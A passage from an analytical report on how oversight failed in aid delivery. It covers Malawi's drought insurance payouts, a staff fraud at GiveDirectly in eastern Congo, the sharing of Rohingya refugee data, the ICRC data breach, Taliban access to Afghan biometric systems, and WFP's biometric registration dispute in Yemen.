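The investigators also knew roughly what answer to expect. In a private presentation that Reeves quotes, the insurer acknowledged several other weaknesses, including the planting rule and the comparison with only five earlier seasons, most of them dry. It said it might have to consider a different kind of model if the corrections did not produce a more plausible estimate. When a team looks for errors until the output seems plausible, that output is weak evidence that it has found the right ones, and later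 seasons are a better test of the corrections.

ActionAid's argument has weaknesses too. Reeves calls the policy an effective economic loss for Malawi, although the payout exceeded the premium by $3.4 million. That claim depends on the insurer's own estimate that early aid is worth four times as much as late aid. ActionAid would prefer a contingency fund that releases money when a trigger is met, but overseers would need to check that trigger too.

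On oversight, though, ActionAid has the stronger case. The insurer's defence covers the software, but Malawi also depended on the people who chose the inputs and on the procedure for correcting those inputs. The working group recognised the error in April but had no power to correct it, and the money took another nine months to arrive.

### Later policies and payouts

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17. The insurer said it had started taking extra steps to verify each country's inputs. The British aid ministry, DFID, accepted e-Pact's recommendations.

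By 2021/22, Malawi was insured again, with a different model. It assumed that farmers grew maize that matures in 100 days, and it counted planting as successful only if at least 20 mm of rain fell in one ten-day period and at least 5 mm in each of the next two. The policy also divided the country into four regions, so that good rain in one would no longer offset a drought in another. Malawian officials had wanted regional cover in 2015, because an earlier scheme based on a national average had never paid out despite droughts.

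That season the model counted 6.4 million affected people, while the government's committee found 3.82 million at risk of food insecurity. The insurer paid the policy's maximum of $14.2 million. A model that isolates the effect of drought should produce a lower figure than a count of hunger from all causes, so the model may have overestimated the damage this time. A government has little reason to challenge an error that brings it more money, so the insurer and its other members would have to look for such errors themselves.

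The aid came much sooner than in 2017. It was scheduled for October 2022 to January 2023 and arrived two to four weeks late. But the list of recipients can be wrong even when the trigger is correct. Of 399 recipients whom Charlot and Mwamlima's team surveyed, 62% reported exclusion errors, in which eligible people are left off the list. Some villages had skipped the public meetings where residents could have checked the lists.

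Malawi received another $11.2 million after the El Niño drought of 2024, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million*. For 2024/25 it had two policies, a standard policy and another designed to pay early in the season if the rains failed. African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025) lists payouts of $3,065,746 and $311,037. Donors paid both premiums.

The early money was for drought-tolerant crops and winter planting. Zodiak Malawi's *Malawi Yet to Use US$311,000 ARC Payout* reported that the government was holding it until the larger payment arrived, to spend the two together. A fast trigger is of little use if the institution receiving the money waits to spend it. By contrast, a drought policy held by the charity Tearfund triggered in Malawi in late February 2025 and immediately released $100,000, which a local partner used for seeds and farmer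 training.

### When the trigger and the fields disagree

The newer policies are meant to prevent disagreement by involving people before the season starts. *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme's case study of the early-payment policies in Malawi and Zambia, describes training national experts in the model and in trigger design. The training addresses one cause of the 2016 failure, but the case study describes no procedure for overriding the model if officials later see crop failures that it missed.

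The insurer is also working on adding seasonal forecasts. It could then release money sooner, but a ground survey would be less useful as a check because the crops might not yet show damage. Surveyors could still check what farmers had planted and whether seedlings had come up.

Reeves recommends a reserve fund for droughts that the index misses, with a set process for reviewing decisions. The rules could specify in advance how large a disagreement starts a review, which survey counts as evidence, who decides and by what date. In 2016, the visits to three districts in April and May might have justified a first instalment while the national survey continued. Outside experts could decide, as they do when committees review famine findings.

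Such a fund would cost money, and governments might press surveyors to exaggerate. Letting reviewers block payments as well as release them would discourage exaggeration, but it could delay every payout. A safer rule would leave automatic payments alone and allow reviewers only to add money from the reserve, up to a fixed limit. This rule would still depend on surveyors whom neither the government nor the insurer could pressure.

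## Eastern Congo, 2022: theft that recruited every layer of checks

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor families through mobile money, lost almost $1.2 million in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022 to its own staff and their accomplices. Some of the people whose job was to report theft were taking part in it, unlike in Malawi, where honest officials saw the error but had no power to correct it.

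Most of the public evidence comes from GiveDirectly itself. The main source is its *Fraud in D.R.C*, an apology published in June 2023 and updated until September 2024. Paul Niehaus, a GiveDirectly co-founder and one of the economists behind the Indian trials of biometric payments, added details in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

### The normal procedure

GiveDirectly usually takes a census of a village, then registers the families who will receive money. Auditors check before and after payment, and call-centre staff phone recipients to ask whether the money arrived.

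Most recipients do not own a SIM card, so GiveDirectly provides one. It works much like a bank card, with a PIN and a link to the owner's government ID. The checks therefore have to establish who holds the SIM. Recipients normally register it with an independent mobile money agent, which keeps GiveDirectly's staff out of that step.

Niehaus described the principle as a separation of powers. The person who enrols a family does not go back to check on them, and other people answer the phones and carry out internal audits. According to GiveDirectly (2021), 80 of its 750 staff worked only on risk, safeguarding and auditing. Internal auditors had reported directly to the chief operating officer since 2016, so they did not formally report to the managers they checked.

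### An exception to protect recipients

In the remote part of South Kivu where GiveDirectly was working, the nearest agent was often far away, and the journey could take recipients through dangerous areas. To protect them, GiveDirectly let its own enrolment team register the cards. This meant that the same team registered each card and handed it over, and no outsider confirmed that the family had received the right one.

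GiveDirectly had made the same exception in other programmes and found no signs of fraud when it later examined them, so the exception did not always lead to theft. Niehaus said that the charity had weighed the danger to recipients against the risk of fraud and got it wrong. It could have kept the exception and added another check, such as having an auditor from a different country visit some of the families before the first payment.

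### How the thieves disabled the checks

Some GiveDirectly staff registered SIM cards in recipients' names, kept them, and put different cards in the recipients' phones. From late August 2022, GiveDirectly sent money to the registered cards, many of which its employees had. Mobile money agents and former employees helped the thieves divert the money.

Several checks should have exposed the theft soon after the first payment, but the thieves recruited local staff in every layer and suppressed the evidence, including complaints from families who had received nothing. Niehaus agreed with the interviewer's guess that the thieves could recruit auditors by offering them a share of the money.

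The main conspirators were leaders whose positions let them corrupt people in every department of the Congo office. The office had between 30 and 100 local staff over the years, so many of them probably knew one another. GiveDirectly later banned staff swaps between its call centre and field teams, which suggests that people had been moving between the two. The departments had separate duties but shared an office and some leaders, so they were vulnerable to common-cause failure, as in the earlier calculation where one corrupt official defeats five checks.

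The thieves chose the most remote villages because they expected few complaints. Almost all roads in eastern Congo are unpaved, and many communities have no reliable network. This isolation had led GiveDirectly to drop a check, and it also made it harder for families to report the theft. A manager in another country could have taken the lack of complaints as a sign that nothing was wrong.

A single honest check might have been enough to expose the theft. The programme had 5,191 families, and the thieves took payments meant for about 1,900 of them, or 37%. If an independent auditor had visited ten families chosen at random from the whole list, the chance of missing every victim would have been about 0.63¹⁰, or 1%. That assumes the auditor could reach every village, and one who avoided the most remote villages for safety might have found nothing wrong. Phone calls could also have failed, because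 a thief might have answered the number on the registered card.

### The money and the delay

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August 2022 | Payments begin, many of them to stolen cards |
| January 2023 | Auditors find signs of fraud in another programme, and GiveDirectly soon pauses payments in South Kivu |
| June 2023 | GiveDirectly publishes a first estimate of about $900,000 and more than 1,700 families |
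| November 2023 | It raises the totals to just under $1.2 million and about 1,900 families, with $11,500 recovered |
| February 2024 | Payments restart, beginning with one village |
| December 2024 | GiveDirectly's target for paying all 5,191 families again |

The first estimate was for theft from one programme, while the second covered SIM fraud and other misconduct by staff across the Congo operations in 2022. GiveDirectly has variously said that the theft lasted from about four months to six. In its most specific account, it says it identified the fraud five months after the first diverted payments.

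GiveDirectly put the final loss at 0.8% of the money it delivered worldwide that year. Donors can use that figure to see how much of an average gift goes missing, but the loss was concentrated in South Kivu. According to Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*, the programme there had $7 million to spend over two years, so even the first estimate of the loss was 13% of its budget.

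About 1% of the loss had been recovered by November 2023. GiveDirectly promised to repay the victims from other funds, but the families waited at least a year and a half after the first stolen payment. The pause also stopped payments to about 3,300 other families in the programme, whose money GiveDirectly does not count as stolen. Continuing to pay would have risked sending more money to the thieves, and the charity had no other safe payment method ready.

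### Who noticed

In January 2023, newly hired internal auditors found signs of fraud in a different programme in nearby Ituri province, where payments had not started. They escalated their concerns, and GiveDirectly stopped the programme before losing any money. It then saw similar signs in South Kivu and paused payments there.

GiveDirectly does not explain why these auditors succeeded where others had failed. The most likely reason is that they were new and the conspirators had not recruited them. Their method may have mattered much less. Niehaus declined to say who had uncovered the theft, to protect those involved, and said only that "eventually we did hear about it". A tip from an employee or a recipient may therefore have helped.

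Over the following weeks, the local prosecutor's office helped GiveDirectly obtain payment records from the telecom company. These confirmed that money had moved from the stolen cards to other accounts. The records were valuable because the charity's Congo staff did not control them. Conspirators who could ignore a complaint or file a false audit could not easily erase a transfer from the telecom company's database.

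GiveDirectly's own records were less useful because a payment to a stolen card looked like any other payment, going to a number registered in the right person's name. The telecom records showed where the money went next but not who was holding each card, so investigators still had to visit villages.

Lynn Yoshikawa of the CALP Network, a group of organisations that work on cash aid, said on the news site Context that stolen food would probably have been harder to trace. Traceability is an advantage of mobile money, but GiveDirectly used the transaction records only after it had grounds for suspicion. A charity could agree in advance with the telecom company to receive regular alerts, for example when dozens of recipients' accounts send money to the same person. The alerts would need to go to someone outside the country office.

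### Did the audit system work?

GiveDirectly wrote that although the theft exposed weaknesses, "it also shows that our audit system does work in identifying fraud". That was true in Ituri, where the auditors found the problem before the first payment and their managers acted on it.

The claim is much weaker for South Kivu. Some members of the audit teams helped hide the theft, and the checks did not stop it during five months of payments. If the monthly payments were about equal, stopping after the first would have saved roughly four-fifths of the money. The discovery also depended on timing, since the theft might have continued without a new programme in Ituri and new auditors to examine it.

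Five months is fairly quick compared with fraud in general. A 2026 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that a typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it (Professional Security, 2026). A third of the cases lasted less than six months, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*.

But those averages include false expense claims and other schemes that their victims may never notice. In South Kivu, families were waiting for the money, and some complained when it did not come. Five months is slow for a theft that hundreds of people could notice after one payment. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the study, and the Congo office had blocked an obvious source of tips.

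Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, said in The NonProfit Times' *Officials Hope Transparency On Theft Will Blunt Criticism* that the loss could have been much worse if GiveDirectly had not been paying close attention. He is probably right, since each further month could have cost the charity about $180,000. An agency that wants the same protection without relying on chance could regularly bring in auditors from other countries whose jobs do not depend on local managers.

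### The repairs

GiveDirectly replaced much of its Congo staff and referred some suspects to the authorities. It also changed its procedures, although some of the changes would have only partly protected against the 2022 scheme.

| Repair | What it should prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients register cards with an agent, and staff may do it only with extra controls | Staff keeping the registered cards | Some agents joined the 2022 theft, and recipients may again face dangerous journeys |
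| No staff swaps between the call centre and field teams | Close ties between people who should check each other | The teams may still share senior managers |
| External hotline | Local managers suppressing reports | People need to know about it and be able to reach it |
| Automated checks of payment and audit data | Problems staying hidden inside one office | False entries by staff can mislead the software |
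| Direct contact between senior country managers and village leaders | Field staff blocking complaints | It would not help if those managers were involved |

The hotline and the automated checks are the most promising because they can get evidence to people outside the country office. The charity uses machine learning to flag possible discrepancies, but if a corrupt employee falsely records that a family received its money, a model that relies on this record may not flag it. Comparing the employee's record with the telecom company's records would make the deception harder.

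By 2024, an independent reporting webform covered every country where GiveDirectly worked, and staff had free hotline numbers in all but three, according to GiveDirectly's *2024 Risk & Ethics Report* (2025). But in 2025, staff and others still raised 70% of concerns about employees and partners directly, for example with a manager, and only 14% through the whistleblower inbox (*2025 Risk & Ethics Report*, 2026). GiveDirectly acknowledges that people may be underusing the formal channels.

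When payments resumed in South Kivu, the charity enrolled one pilot village and confirmed that the money arrived before enrolling others. Internal auditors had to finish checking each village before its first payment, and the call centre, field staff and auditors checked again after every monthly payment. As in Ituri, this gives the charity a chance to stop before money is lost. It works only if the auditors are honest, and it makes families wait longer.

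GiveDirectly later also blocked SIM swaps, in which a fraudster typically persuades or bribes someone at a phone company to move a customer's number to a new card. That block would not have stopped the South Kivu thieves, because they already held the registered cards. The Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC* nonetheless describes the 2022 case as a SIM-swapping scandal.

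### What outsiders could verify

GiveDirectly commissioned two outside assessments of its fraud controls. By November 2023, the accounting firm Grant Thornton had assessed the controls in Congo, and Humentum, a non-profit that advises charities on finance, was finishing its assessment of those worldwide. GiveDirectly published a short list of improvements, but the assessments do not appear to be public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the assessors agreed with GiveDirectly's explanation or recommended changes that it rejected.

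Africanews (2023), Context and The NonProfit Times relied on GiveDirectly's statements and outside experts, and none quoted a family that lost money to the thieves. These families could have said when they first complained, who answered, and whether anyone threatened them or told them to keep waiting. GiveDirectly's apology linked to stories from neighbours who had received their money, which show what the victims missed out on but not what happened when they asked for help.

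Accounts also differed on whether the problem extended beyond Congo. Africanews cited a report by The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, that GiveDirectly was auditing another of its programmes in sub-Saharan Africa. The Associated Press could not verify this. GiveDirectly said that full checks in all its other countries had found no signs of significant fraud.

The charity had reasons to withhold some details, including legal proceedings and the safety of its staff. It also published facts that damaged its reputation, such as the involvement of its own auditors, which are easier to believe than its reassurances. The public evidence is enough to explain the basic method of the theft, but not to show which check failed first or how many honest employees tried to raise the alarm.

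### The trade-off returned in 2025

Detected fraud fell from 0.31% of the money GiveDirectly delivered in 2023 to 0.19% in 2024, then rose to 0.27% in 2025, partly because the charity changed how it calculated the figure. These rates include only known losses, so an office that stopped investigating would also report less fraud. Niehaus warned that staff who are told to expect no losses stop discovering and reporting them.

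The charity has become more suspicious when it receives few reports of harm. In 2024, it enrolled and paid 28,657 people in Nigeria and Bangladesh without meeting them, and received only two safeguarding reports, which cover possible abuse and other harm. At that year's average of 6 reports per 1,000 recipients, it would have expected about 170. Niehaus, writing for the board, said that such implausibly low rates suggested a problem rather than a success.

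Fighting in eastern Congo in early 2025 again forced GiveDirectly to choose between safety and direct contact. In a pilot, the charity used AI to help find displaced people, invited them by text message and paid them through mobile money. GiveDirectly's *Research* (2026) summarises an evaluation by the American Institutes for Research, which found that 53% of recipients got money within 24 hours of signing up. For 72%, it was the first help they had received.

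But the remote project lost 2.98% of its money to fraud in 2025, about six times the limit GiveDirectly sets for its work as a whole. GiveDirectly blamed the lack of direct contact. Keeping its staff away from recipients removed the opportunity that employees had abused in 2022, but mobile money agents could still steal, and nobody from the charity was there to see it. The evaluation covered an early phase and mainly assessed whether the money arrived quickly, was well targeted and was useful, so the loss does not contradict it.

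A similar change in Malawi had a better result because the charity caught the problem before paying. It cut its visits before payment from two to one, and the share of ineligible people among those enrolled reached 9.8% in August 2025. Extra, unplanned checks reduced that share to 0.8%.

More checking can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Some displaced families had no SIM card or mobile account in their own name and often waited weeks for GiveDirectly to confirm their identity. The evaluation found that families who received money sooner were less likely to take their children out of school. For the next round, GiveDirectly has added identity checks and a 30-minute delay before each payment, which it says have reduced theft and bribes so far. The delay is meant to stop fraud by agents, presumably by giving recipients time to leave the agent's shop before the money arrives.

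## Refugee and aid data reached by governments and attackers

GiveDirectly added identity checks in Congo to keep money away from thieves. Such checks require an agency to keep records of who people are, and in a conflict those records can endanger the people they describe. For example, a hostile government can use a list of families entitled to food to find those families. Nobody can recall a list once it has been copied, so an overseer has to act before the data leave the agency.

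Agencies rely heavily on consent, which lets people refuse to give their data or to let it be shared. Before a project starts, they may also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which studies how the project's data could harm people. Data minimisation means collecting and storing only the data the task requires, which leaves less for anyone to take.

### Rohingya registration in Bangladesh

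In 2017, a military crackdown in Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, signed a data-sharing agreement with the Bangladeshi government in January 2018, and the two began registering refugees together that June, recording their fingerprints, iris scans, photographs, relatives and places of origin. Refugees over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services.

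Bangladesh also wanted the data so that Myanmar could decide which refugees to take back. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names with biometric and other details. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up the lists, but that those from 2019 onwards used non-digital copies of data from the joint registration, such as images of thumbprints.

UNHCR's own rules should have made this difficult. Its guidelines said it should not share information on individual cases with the authorities of a refugee's home country. Its data policy required an impact assessment before any transfer that might harm people. Its handbook on repatriation warned against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because refugees might think they had to agree to return to get aid. But UNHCR had to enforce these rules on itself, and a former senior staff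 member told Human Rights Watch that it had no procedures for enforcing the data policy and generally did not carry out the assessments.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021. All but one said staff had told them to register for the Smart Card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three learned of a possible link to repatriation only after giving their data. One man found a box on his printed receipt ticked "yes" for sharing, though nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee whom staff asked said he agreed because he thought he would otherwise lose the card.

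UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. According to its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff told each family that the registration was mainly for protection, documents and aid, and asked for consent to share data with aid partners. They asked separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share the family's data with Myanmar to establish where the family had lived and its right to return. Staff counselled refugees in their own languages, explained that the two processes were not linked, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. An information campaign had already explained that refusing would not affect anyone's aid, and families who refused still received the same services. UNHCR added that any return had to be voluntary and that conditions in Myanmar did not yet allow safe return.

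In its replies to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR argued that the handbook's warning covers registration for an actual return, not a check on who is eligible to return. Most Rohingya had no papers proving they came from Myanmar, so UNHCR saw the check as a way to protect their right to go home. It said it had not done a "full-fledged" impact assessment, but had made several risk assessments and written precautions into the agreement with Bangladesh. It also said its staff had looked for harm from the data sharing and found none. It conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped some refugees understand the process.

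### What each side's evidence supports

The interviews can't show how often staff failed to ask. The interviewees were not a random sample, 21 of them were on lists that Myanmar had approved for return, and they may have been recalling a conversation from two years earlier. But 23 such accounts are hard to reconcile with a UNHCR official's claim that staff "always asked this question".

UNHCR's statement is good evidence of the procedure it designed but weaker evidence of what happened at each desk. UNHCR says that families signed a consent form, while the refugees said they had signed nothing and had answered questions from an officer who typed. An independent auditor could check this by comparing a random sample of the forms with the accounts of the people named on them.

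UNHCR said that the vast majority consented but did not say how many people refused. In 2021 it put the Rohingya refugee population in Bangladesh at about 880,000, and Bangladesh had sent 830,000 names. If Bangladesh left out everyone who refused, at most about 50,000 people, or 6%, did so. This estimate is rough because the population changed and the 2018 lists apparently used other records. A rate of agreement this high could mean that refugees wanted proof of their right to return, or that few of them knew they could refuse.

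UNHCR and Human Rights Watch largely agree about the impact assessment. UNHCR did not do a full one, and Human Rights Watch objects that the smaller assessments apparently ignored Bangladesh's forced returns of Rohingya in the 1970s and 1990s. Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by 2021, but all 21 people who learned that Myanmar had approved them for return left their shelters and hid in other camps, which is itself a harm.

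### The same lists under a military government

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, so a different government now holds the lists. By the end of July 2026, it had checked 426,545 of 828,824 names, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). The government accepted 308,797 people as former residents, could not verify 113,507, and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism.

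These numbers partly support both sides. Myanmar's rulers call the Rohingya illegal settlers from Bangladesh, but they have now acknowledged that more than 300,000 of them used to live in Myanmar, which is the kind of recognition UNHCR hoped for. However, nobody has returned under the repatriation arrangements of 2018 and 2019, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026), and 4,241 people now face an accusation that could lead to their arrest if they did. In 2021, a refugee on a Myanmar list of suspected militants told Human Rights Watch that he thought the approval of his return might be a trap.

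Refugees can lose aid for refusing biometric registration. *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (The Diplomat, 2025) reports that in 2025 UNHCR and the government cut off food aid to about 300 to 400 Rohingya families who would not give fingerprints and iris scans. Many had lived in the camps since the early 1990s. The families said they had also lost cooking fuel and access to clinics. UNHCR replied that health facilities, shelter and schooling remained open to everyone and that the families could still register, in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*. The cutoff didn't break UNHCR's 2018 promise, which covered only people who refused to share their data with Myanmar, but families who must give biometrics to receive food are not consenting freely.

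UNHCR also said in that statement that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. This is consistent with its earlier account only because Bangladesh shared the data.

More Bangladeshi offices are due to get access to refugees' data. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* describes an arrangement for 2026 under which seven authorities, including the home affairs ministry and the Election Commission, can see the data through a new government-built database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* mentions legal SIM cards as one early benefit. The Election Commission, however, wants to use the data to find Rohingya who try to register as Bangladeshi voters, according to the bdnews24.com story *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). In August 2025, five months after an agreement to give the commission access, UNHCR had still not done so, which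 suggests that an agency holding the only full copy of the data can at least delay a new use.

### The Red Cross breach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps people find relatives they have lost contact with through war, disaster or migration. On 9 November 2021, hackers broke into servers used for this work. The servers held names, locations and contact details for more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees.

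The ICRC had several layers of protection, including encryption, anti-malware software and a process for installing security updates, all of which its own technical staff had to maintain. The hackers got in through a critical flaw in a login module because the ICRC had not yet installed the available update. They then disguised themselves as legitimate users or administrators, so they could reach the data despite the encryption. Anti-malware tools blocked some of their files but missed most. A security company hired by the ICRC noticed an anomaly only after the ICRC had installed more advanced detection software in a planned upgrade. On 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, the ICRC established what had happened.

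ICRC (2022) compares the 70 days it took to identify the breach with an industry average of 212 days. The comparison shows that detection was relatively fast, but the hackers needed much less than 70 days to copy a list of names, and the ICRC says it must presume they did.

The ICRC took the compromised servers offline as soon as it identified the breach. Its other servers were unaffected because it keeps parts of its network separate. The ICRC's director-general, Mardini, reported in the open letter *ICRC cyber-attack* that staff fell back on simple spreadsheets to keep tracing missing people at a minimal level. The ICRC later restored the service with two-factor authentication and better threat detection, after outside specialists had tried to break in and failed. It also changed how it manages security flaws.

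Telling half a million people took longer. Staff used phone calls, hotlines, letters and public announcements, and travelled to some remote communities to inform people in person. In June 2022, they were still trying to reach others, such as migrants who had moved on.

The ICRC disclosed the date of the break-in, the exact flaw the attackers used and its own failure to fix it in time. This admission is more useful than Mardini's letter, which stressed the attackers' skill and a weakness that none of the defences had detected. A prompt update would have closed the route the attackers used, though they may well have been skilled. The ICRC withheld details of its network and of where the affected people came from, since either could have helped another attacker.

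The ICRC could not establish who was responsible for the hack. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Had Access to Red Cross Network for 70 Days* cites a report by the journalist Brian Krebs that someone using an email address linked to an Iranian influence operation tried to sell what they claimed was Red Cross data. The ICRC said it did not know of any of the information being published or traded.

Neither consent nor the ICRC's legal immunities could have stopped this theft. A government might respect an agreement with the Red Cross, but the hackers had no such agreement. Collecting less data would also have been difficult, because a tracing service has to compare the details of people searching in one country with those of people found in another.

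### Afghanistan after August 2021

The Afghan systems had a different weakness. Foreign governments and institutions paid for them on the assumption that a friendly government would control them. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of ministries, offices and some of the equipment. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, examined six systems:

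| System | Foreign support | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity cards | US, EU and World Bank money | A Taliban commander reportedly said his unit was tapping into national systems |
| US military biometric database | Built for the US Defense Department | Reported capture of handheld scanners, each able to store several thousand profiles |
| Afghan biometric database of suspects, soldiers and police | FBI support | Unknown |
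| Army and police payroll | US Defense Department money | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | The US funded the service | An anonymous former official's claim, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
| Supreme Court payroll | Possibly EU money | Judges' suspicions, based on searches and an arrest |

Most of this is evidence that the Taliban could have used the data. There is much less evidence that they did, and some of the clearest dates from before the takeover. In 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that Taliban fighters had used biometric scanners to identify members of the security forces among bus passengers, and had then killed those they identified.

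A former military commander said that the Taliban detained him for 12 days in November 2021, after the takeover, and took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He recognised the US-made scanner from his training. His captors told him they would kill him if it confirmed that he had been in the military, but it found no match. His account is first-hand evidence that the Taliban tried to use biometrics to identify him, though it comes from one man and doesn't show which database they searched.

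The judges' evidence is less direct. One said Taliban members looking for her had gone to her mother's home. She believed only the Supreme Court's system contained that address, but a neighbour or former colleague could also have given it to them. Members of a judges' messaging group said fingerprints had helped the Taliban identify a judge in Bamiyan, and that the Taliban had arrested him when he tried to renew his passport. Human Rights Watch had separately documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former security force members between August and October 2021, but did not trace those cases to a database.

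The payroll for soldiers and police is the most disputed case. A UN staff member thought the Taliban had "unfettered access" to every government system. A former government adviser said that staff at two ministries lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technology officers believed the US had removed the servers and blocked the system. If the officers were right, someone abroad could still cut off access and did so before the city fell.

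Afghanistan had no data protection law. In 2015, a review ordered by the president raised concerns about the security of the identity card system. Human Rights Watch asked the US, the EU, the World Bank and several companies what risks they had assessed and what protections they had set up, and received no substantive answer it could publish. It is therefore unclear whether anyone planned for a Taliban victory.

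Some Afghans had taken precautions before the government fell. A former deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges interviewed did not give their real profession. These false entries still protected them after the government fell, but could not prevent identification by fingerprint, and the court payroll contained the judges' real details.

### A leak in Britain

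In February 2022, a British defence ministry official mistakenly disclosed data on another group of Afghans, who had applied to move to the UK because of their past work. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025. By May 2025, more than 16,000 affected people had moved to the UK, some under existing schemes, according to Al-Monitor (2025).

Rimmer (2025) reassessed the danger in *Policy Context Review*, a review for the government. He concluded that the list was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", because the Taliban already had so much data on the former government's personnel (quoted in Civil Service World's *‘Serious departmental error’*, 2025). Leigh Day, a law firm acting for people on the list, points out that the review could not rule out an additional threat. According to the BBC's *What we know so far about Afghan data breach*, nobody can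 say definitively whether the leak led to harm.

Rimmer's reasoning is plausible, but it treats the data lost in 2021 as a reason to worry less about the data lost in 2022. The secrecy may have kept the list from the Taliban for longer, but people who did not know about the leak could not decide whether to move house or go into hiding. The ICRC, by contrast, confirmed and announced its breach in the same month.

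### Food and fingerprints in Yemen

The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group, control Yemen's capital, Sana'a, and much of the north. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) said that people were diverting food there from those who needed it most. It wanted to choose recipients independently and register their biometrics (fingerprints, irises or faces), so that local officials could not fill the lists with names of their choosing. FEWS NET (2019), a famine-warning service, recorded WFP's complaints that the authorities were blocking access to some of the neediest people and hindering registration.

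When talks stalled in June 2019, WFP stopped general food aid in Sana'a city. *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* put the number of people affected at 850,000, about 8.5% of the 10 million WFP had been reaching each month. WFP kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. A briefing for its board, WFP (2019), shows that it would consider a wider suspension if the authorities rejected registration outright.

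The pressure led the authorities to sign a document on 3 August allowing WFP to identify and register families independently, and WFP announced that it would resume distributions after Eid and start introducing a smartcard (WFP (2019)). "We have written guarantees from the Houthis," a spokesperson said in UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). Arab News' *UN resumes Sanaa aid distribution halted after Houthi thefts* reported that the plan was to register 9 million people in Houthi-held areas with a system already used in areas under the rival government.

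As a result, people in Sana'a missed two months of rations. Juma'a Saleh, a diabetic mother of eight, said in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Yemenis welcome return of food aid in Sanaa* that she had often found no food for her children. She borrowed from neighbours and could not repay them, and her daughter went without medicine for a kidney and bladder condition because the family had to buy food.

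Suspending aid is one of the few sanctions an agency can apply to an armed group, and continuing to deliver would also have left some families hungry if others were taking their food. But a suspension works only if the authorities mind it more than giving up control of the lists. WFP limited the harm by suspending aid in only one city and exempting the most vulnerable people. In Bangladesh in 2025, the pressure fell on the people whose biometrics the agency wanted, and they had much less power to resist.

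Relations with the Houthis later became much worse. On 31 August 2025, Houthi forces raided the offices of WFP, UNICEF and the World Health Organization in Sana'a and detained 11 staff (Magdy, 2025, *Houthi forces raid UN food and children's agencies in Yemen's capital*). The rights group CIHRS said the raiders demanded staff by name, took laptops and servers, and searched people's phones. DW also reported the loss of data storage devices. In October, Houthi forces took phones, servers and computers from a UN compound, according to a UN official cited in The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana’a*.

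By January 2026, the Houthis had removed telecommunications equipment from at least six unstaffed UN offices (Le Poidevin, 2026). WFP was ending the contracts of all 365 staff in Houthi-held areas, citing a lack of funds and safety, according to Arab News' *UN says Yemen's Houthis seized telecoms equipment, vehicles*. It is unclear whether any of the seized devices held aid recipients' biometrics. An agency that has lost its servers, communications and staff would struggle to find out, let alone warn those affected.

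### Storing less or promising more

The ICRC adopted a stricter approach to biometrics in August 2019, the same month as WFP's agreement in Yemen. Its policy (ICRC, 2019) allows it to put a recipient's biometrics on a card that the person keeps, but not to hold them in a database. At a distribution point, a scanner can compare a finger with the print stored on the card. Anyone who objects must still get the service without giving biometrics. Before starting a project, staff must assess whether the ICRC and its partners could resist a demand from the authorities for the data. Such an assessment would have been useful in Kabul and Cox's Bazar.

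The policy allows a transfer to a government only under five conditions. The transfer must serve someone's vital interest and help the government meet a humanitarian obligation. The person must know about it and not object, unless they are missing or dead, and an impact assessment must not find risks that outweigh the benefits. The government must also commit in writing to use the data only for that purpose. The ICRC therefore still relies on governments' promises, but only for data it has decided to collect and pass on.

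A limit on storage has a better chance of surviving a change of government, because nobody in the new government has to honour it.

| Limit | What it depends on after a takeover |
|---|---|
| The agency never collected the data | Nothing further |
| Biometrics are only on the person's card | The holder keeping the card out of the wrong hands |
| Servers are abroad, or someone abroad can block access | Someone acting before the new rulers copy the data |
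| The person consented to one use | The new rulers respecting that consent |
| The old government promised in writing to limit its use | The new rulers keeping their predecessors' promise |

The stronger limits weaken checks on fraud. A card can show that its holder is the person who enrolled, but not whether that person has also enrolled under another name. To find duplicates, software has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered. An agency can't simply scramble fingerprints as a website scrambles passwords, because that method needs an exact match and two scans of the same finger are never identical (ICRC, 2021). WFP wanted registration in Yemen to stop diversion, so the ICRC's policy would have left part of WFP's problem unsolved.

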